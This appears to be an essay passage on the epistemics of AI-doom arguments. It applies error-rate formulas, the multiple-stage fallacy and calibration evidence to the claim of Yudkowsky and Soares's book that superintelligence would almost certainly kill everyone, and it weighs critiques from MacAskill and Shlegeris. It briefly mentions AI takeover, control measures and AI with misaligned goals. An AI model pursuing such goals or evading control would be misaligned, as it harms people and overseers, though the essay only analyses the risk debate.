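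Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* states the argument as three premises: people are on a path to building superhuman AI, it will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and we don't know how to ensure it uses that power for good. A reader could accept all three and still put the risk at 20 percent. Not knowing how to ensure a good result is very different from knowing the result will be bad, and the second premise is supposed to justify moving from one to the other. Much of the disagreement between people who are worried about AI and people who are nearly certain of catastrophe is about this premise.

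Statistics about other people's errors can give us good reason to doubt an argument, even though, as defenders of the book can fairly say, they don't show which premise is false. If one in five tax returns an accountant prepares contains a serious mistake, a client should worry about hers even if she hasn't found one in it. Checking it herself may reassure her, as long as she is good at spotting mistakes.

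### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of doubt. They were writing about safety reports for physics experiments that some people feared might destroy the Earth. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion, they point out, really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. The overall probability is

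P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound.

Suppose an argument makes catastrophe 99 percent likely if it is sound, and we think it has an 80 percent chance of being sound. If it isn't sound, we would put the risk at 10 percent. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.812, or about 81 percent. Even if the argument, when sound, made catastrophe certain, the overall risk would rise by less than one percentage point.

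The 10 percent is the risk we would estimate if the argument turned out to be unsound. It needn't be close to zero, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion and AI might cause a catastrophe in some other way. The table shows how much this figure affects the overall estimate when a sound argument would make catastrophe 99 percent likely.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback 1% | Fallback 10% | Fallback 50% | Fallback 90% |
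|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| 80% | 79% | 81% | 89% | 97% |
| 95% | 94% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

Suppose a person would put the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent if an argument for it were sound and at 10 percent if it were flawed. To reach 95 percent overall, she must be about 95.5 percent sure that the argument is sound. If she would put the chance at 90 percent even if the argument were flawed, she needs to be only 56 percent sure, but then she was nearly convinced without it. To reach Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent from 10 percent, she must believe there is at most one chance in 9,000 that the argument is flawed, even if a sound argument would make catastrophe certain.

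Scott Alexander later made a similar point about elections in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagines a statistical model that gives a candidate 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument, but the confidence outside it should be much lower, because programmers write bugs and staff mix up the candidates' names far more often than once in a billion times.

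Alexander argues that if we stop trusting the model, we return to what we would have believed without it, which for an unfamiliar election is about 50 percent. This is his answer to the objection that a flaw is as likely to have made the figure too low as too high. One exception is a billion-ticket lottery, where it is reasonable to give a single ticket a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, because even if we have misunderstood the lottery, we have no reason to think the mistake favors that ticket.

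A real model came close to Alexander's example in 2016. Just before the presidential election, Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 98 to 99 percent. It added that a more conservative assumption would lower this to about 95 percent, and that such probabilities are difficult to estimate above 90 percent. FiveThirtyEight's model gave her 60 to 70 percent. Donald Trump's victory favored the more cautious model by at least 15 to 1, and the choice of assumption had mattered more than the calculations that followed from it.

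Nobody knows how often arguments like the one for AI catastrophe are unsound, so the 80 percent is only an illustration. Ord and colleagues looked for error rates in other fields. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, since many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill.

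Ord and colleagues divide the flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The argument for AI catastrophe involves little calculation. Its theory is a general account of how very capable minds pursue goals, and its model applies that account to the AI that companies will actually build. Either could be wrong in a way that nobody has thought of.

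A safety report for an American particle collider shows why the fallback figure matters. The report used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers noticed that part of the argument overlooked the survivorship problem. When they corrected it, the risk came out even lower, at less than one in a trillion, so the report's conclusion held even though its argument was flawed.

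### Counting the same doubt twice

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their confidence already allows for the chance that they are mistaken. If so, applying the formula would count that doubt twice. In the example, the formula lowered 99 percent to 81 percent. Applying it again would lower the estimate to 67 percent without any new evidence.

*In defence of epistemic modesty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests separating the probability a person reaches by her own lights, say 80 percent, from the one she reaches after taking account of what equally well-informed people think, say 60 percent. It says the first is usually more helpful to publish, because other people can combine it with theirs. Someone who publishes a near-certain estimate of the first kind isn't necessarily overconfident, but her readers shouldn't adopt it without adjustment. The book's thesis gives no percentage,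 so readers can't tell which kind of confidence it expresses.

Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, since that would take another argument about it. A person can allow for that possibility, but may not allow enough. The volunteers in the 1977 experiments gave the probability that each of their answers was right. Those probabilities should have included every reason for doubt, but about a fifth of the answers they were certain of were wrong. A hit rate therefore corrects for doubt that people may think they have already taken into account. The hit rate also includes cases where people had a bad argument, so anyone who has already used one to recalibrate an estimate shouldn't apply the soundness formula as well.

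### Splitting a claim into stages

A critic can make almost any claim look improbable by listing enough conditions for it. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50 percent chance at each (0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent). When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of winning from there, but prediction markets gave Trump 74 percent, and he went on to win.

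Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They forget that the probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and it is hard to predict how much one's opinion of him would change. People also overlook other routes to the same result. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will drive the product towards zero. Yudkowsky thinks this last mistake is especially dangerous for people who have read a lot about overconfidence, because they hesitate to give any stage 90 percent.

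A critic of the book could make all three mistakes. If she gives each of its four premises an 80 percent chance and multiplies them, she gets a 41 percent chance that all four hold. But a superintelligence with goals very different from ours may be more likely to want our resources, so the third premise deserves a higher probability once we assume the first two. Taking 41 percent as the total risk also assumes that we are safe if any premise fails. With the figures used earlier, 99 percent if all the premises hold and 10 percent otherwise, the risk is 46 percent. If the risk when a premise fails is 40 percent instead of 10, the total is 64 percent.

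Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Jeff Kaufman, the programmer who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had avoided most of these mistakes. Each of his probabilities assumed that the earlier steps had gone well, and he had wanted cryonics to work. He agrees that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row. But he says businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a process by multiplying the rates for each step, and do much better than if they guessed the total. In the comments on Kaufman's Facebook post, someone who had made forecasts for the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

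Dividing a claim into stages is useful, but people can misuse it in either direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many routes to an event can push its estimated probability too high. Suppose one person lists ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive superintelligence, gives each an 80 percent chance, and gets an 11 percent chance of survival. Another lists ten things that must all happen for AI to kill everyone, also at 80 percent each, and gets an 11 percent chance of extinction. Their estimates of the risk are 89 and 11 percent, and they differ only because each person treated a different outcome as needing ten conditions. Before relying on either number, we would want to know why that outcome is the one that needs so many conditions.

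### Doubt about arguments for safety

The soundness formula applies equally to people who think the risk is tiny. Suppose a skeptic has an argument that puts the risk at 0.1 percent. If the argument has the same 80 percent chance of being sound and the fallback is again 10 percent, the overall risk is 2.1 percent, about 20 times her original estimate. Ord and colleagues focused on very low estimates because the formula changes them so much. In their main example, a one-in-a-billion risk becomes one in a million when the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and the fallback is also one in a thousand.

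*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the book against a critical review by the philosopher Will MacAskill. It argues that anyone who expects things to go well is relying on several assumptions at once, and that it seems hard to be more than 90 percent confident in all of them, which leaves a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill answered in the comments that Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, are not arguing for a 10 percent chance of ruin, and that he was not arguing against one.

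Both points are right. Doubt about the arguments for safety is a good reason to reject an estimate of 0.1 percent, but it can't justify one of 95 percent. MacAskill considers the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", for example between 1 and 40 percent, and had earlier said on a podcast that it was 1 to 10 percent. Using 1 and 40 percent as the fallback figures in the original example gives an overall risk of between 79 and 87 percent. Someone who finds the book's argument convincing can therefore accept MacAskill's view of the risk that remains if the argument fails and still reach a much higher estimate than his.

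MacAskill doesn't find the argument convincing. He asks how anyone can be so confident that all the work people might do before superintelligence arrives will be insufficient. That work could include help from AI almost as capable as humans, and extra time gained through control measures or deals with AIs that have the wrong goals. Yudkowsky has been pessimistic about that work for years. Kraus recalls a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fools' joke, in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, "or even try very hard".

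One commenter reversed MacAskill's question and asked why we should be so confident that the work will be sufficient. This would be a good reply to someone who put the risk near zero, but MacAskill's range goes up to 40 percent, so he doesn't need to be confident that the work will succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares's position does require confidence that it will fail.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris made a related criticism in an exchange with the post's author. The author had said that he cares far more about agreement on weaker claims, such as that the companies are reckless and that governments should get involved, than about whether the risk is 20 to 50 percent or higher. Shlegeris agreed that the weaker claims matter most for decisions. But he said the book emphasizes a much stronger claim, that on present trends superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and in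 his opinion fails to justify it.

### What could earn an exception

Many of the worst-performing experts in Tetlock's study also had a theory that seemed to settle the question. The economist John Cochrane defended these "hedgehogs" by arguing that they understand causes and should therefore be good at conditional forecasts of what will happen if someone adopts a policy. Tetlock had mostly asked for unconditional forecasts. Cochrane's argument would suit Yudkowsky and Soares, whose claim is also conditional.

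Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* that the idea deserved a test, but they doubted it because they knew of almost no evidence that experts predict the consequences of a change any better than they predict the change itself. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, since a forecaster who is wrong can say that nobody met the condition exactly as he intended. They thought a more plausible defense was that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the correct predictions of very surprising events, though they also raise many false alarms. That is a good reason to listen to someone who predicts extinction, but it gives little support for near-certainty that he is right.

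An argument justifies more confidence than the track record allows only if it has some feature that sound arguments have more often than unsound ones. Strong conviction isn't enough, because people feel it about bad arguments too. Suppose we initially give an argument an even chance of being sound, and it passes a test that 95 percent of sound arguments and 30 percent of unsound ones would pass. Its chance of being sound rises to 76 percent. If it passes three independent tests like this, the chance rises to 97 percent. Ord and colleagues recommend several tests of this kind, and the argument for catastrophe has so far done only moderately well on them.

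Anyone with the right training can check a calculation line by line for mistakes. The premises about superintelligence are in ordinary language, and careful readers disagree about whether they are true. Researchers can test part of the first premise on present systems by looking for behavior that developers tried to train out and couldn't. But failures in weaker systems can't establish the second premise, that a superintelligence's goals would almost never be acceptable.

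Reviewers also disagree about how clearly the book sets out its steps. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but the reviewer isn't persuaded because the book leaves out counterarguments they consider crucial. In *More Was Possible*, Collier writes that the book never fully explains some of its premises and is less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes the book's "daisy chain of thought experiments". Thought experiments can show that something is possible, and sometimes that it is likely, but a conclusion drawn from a series of them is only as reliable as the steps connecting them.

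If a theory of disaster also predicts smaller and more common disasters, Ord and colleagues suggest checking those predictions against what happens. The argument about superintelligence yields few predictions that people could check beforehand. It doesn't specify a date, and good behavior by today's AI is only weak evidence against it, because the danger is supposed to come from AI far more capable than any now in use. If the argument implies a 90 percent chance that present systems behave well, and its critics put the chance at 95 percent, then observing good behavior favors the critics' view by a ratio of only 95 to 90.

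The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They have an interest in the outcome, since they were replying to people who say that their work at the company Mechanize will destroy the world. A claim about a one-time event can be true even if nobody can test it in advance, but without tests, neither its supporters nor its critics can find out early that they are wrong. Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology could be tested because it had a date, and it failed.

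A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can justify much more confidence. Suppose two independent arguments for catastrophe each have an 80 percent chance of being sound, and either would be sufficient by itself. The chance that both fail is only 4 percent. If the risk is again 99 percent when at least one argument is sound and 10 percent when neither is, the overall risk is 95 percent, compared with 81 percent for one argument alone.

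Physicists took this approach after critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A 2008 analysis used a series of arguments, each covering cases in which the earlier ones fail. The first was that such black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, the physicists showed that the black holes would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

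The case for AI catastrophe has less independent support. Bensinger and colleagues wrote their essay independently of the book, but they work at the same institute and rely on many of the same ideas, so a mistake in one would probably be in the other. Understanding AI notes that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another of the most respected AI researchers, take Yudkowsky's concerns seriously. Their views independently support the claim that the danger is real, but Hinton's own estimates are far below 95 percent.

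Ord and colleagues also recommend dividing a risk assessment between a team that tries to be objective and a team of devil's advocates. The two teams then criticize each other's work over several rounds, which reduces the chance that people find a danger, or its absence, because they expected to. The public argument over the book has loosely followed this model, but it hasn't always worked well. Shlegeris says that people at MIRI often take "this will probably be fine because of Y" to mean that Y guarantees safety, and the writer who replied to MacAskill admitted that he had been overconfident in his reading of MacAskill's views.

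It would be good evidence for the argument if critics who knew it well had tried hard to refute it and become as confident as its proponents. MacAskill and Shlegeris know the argument well and think the danger is serious, but they remain unconvinced that catastrophe is nearly certain. Their disagreement is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, because people the argument convinces tend to become its advocates, and we stop counting them as critics.
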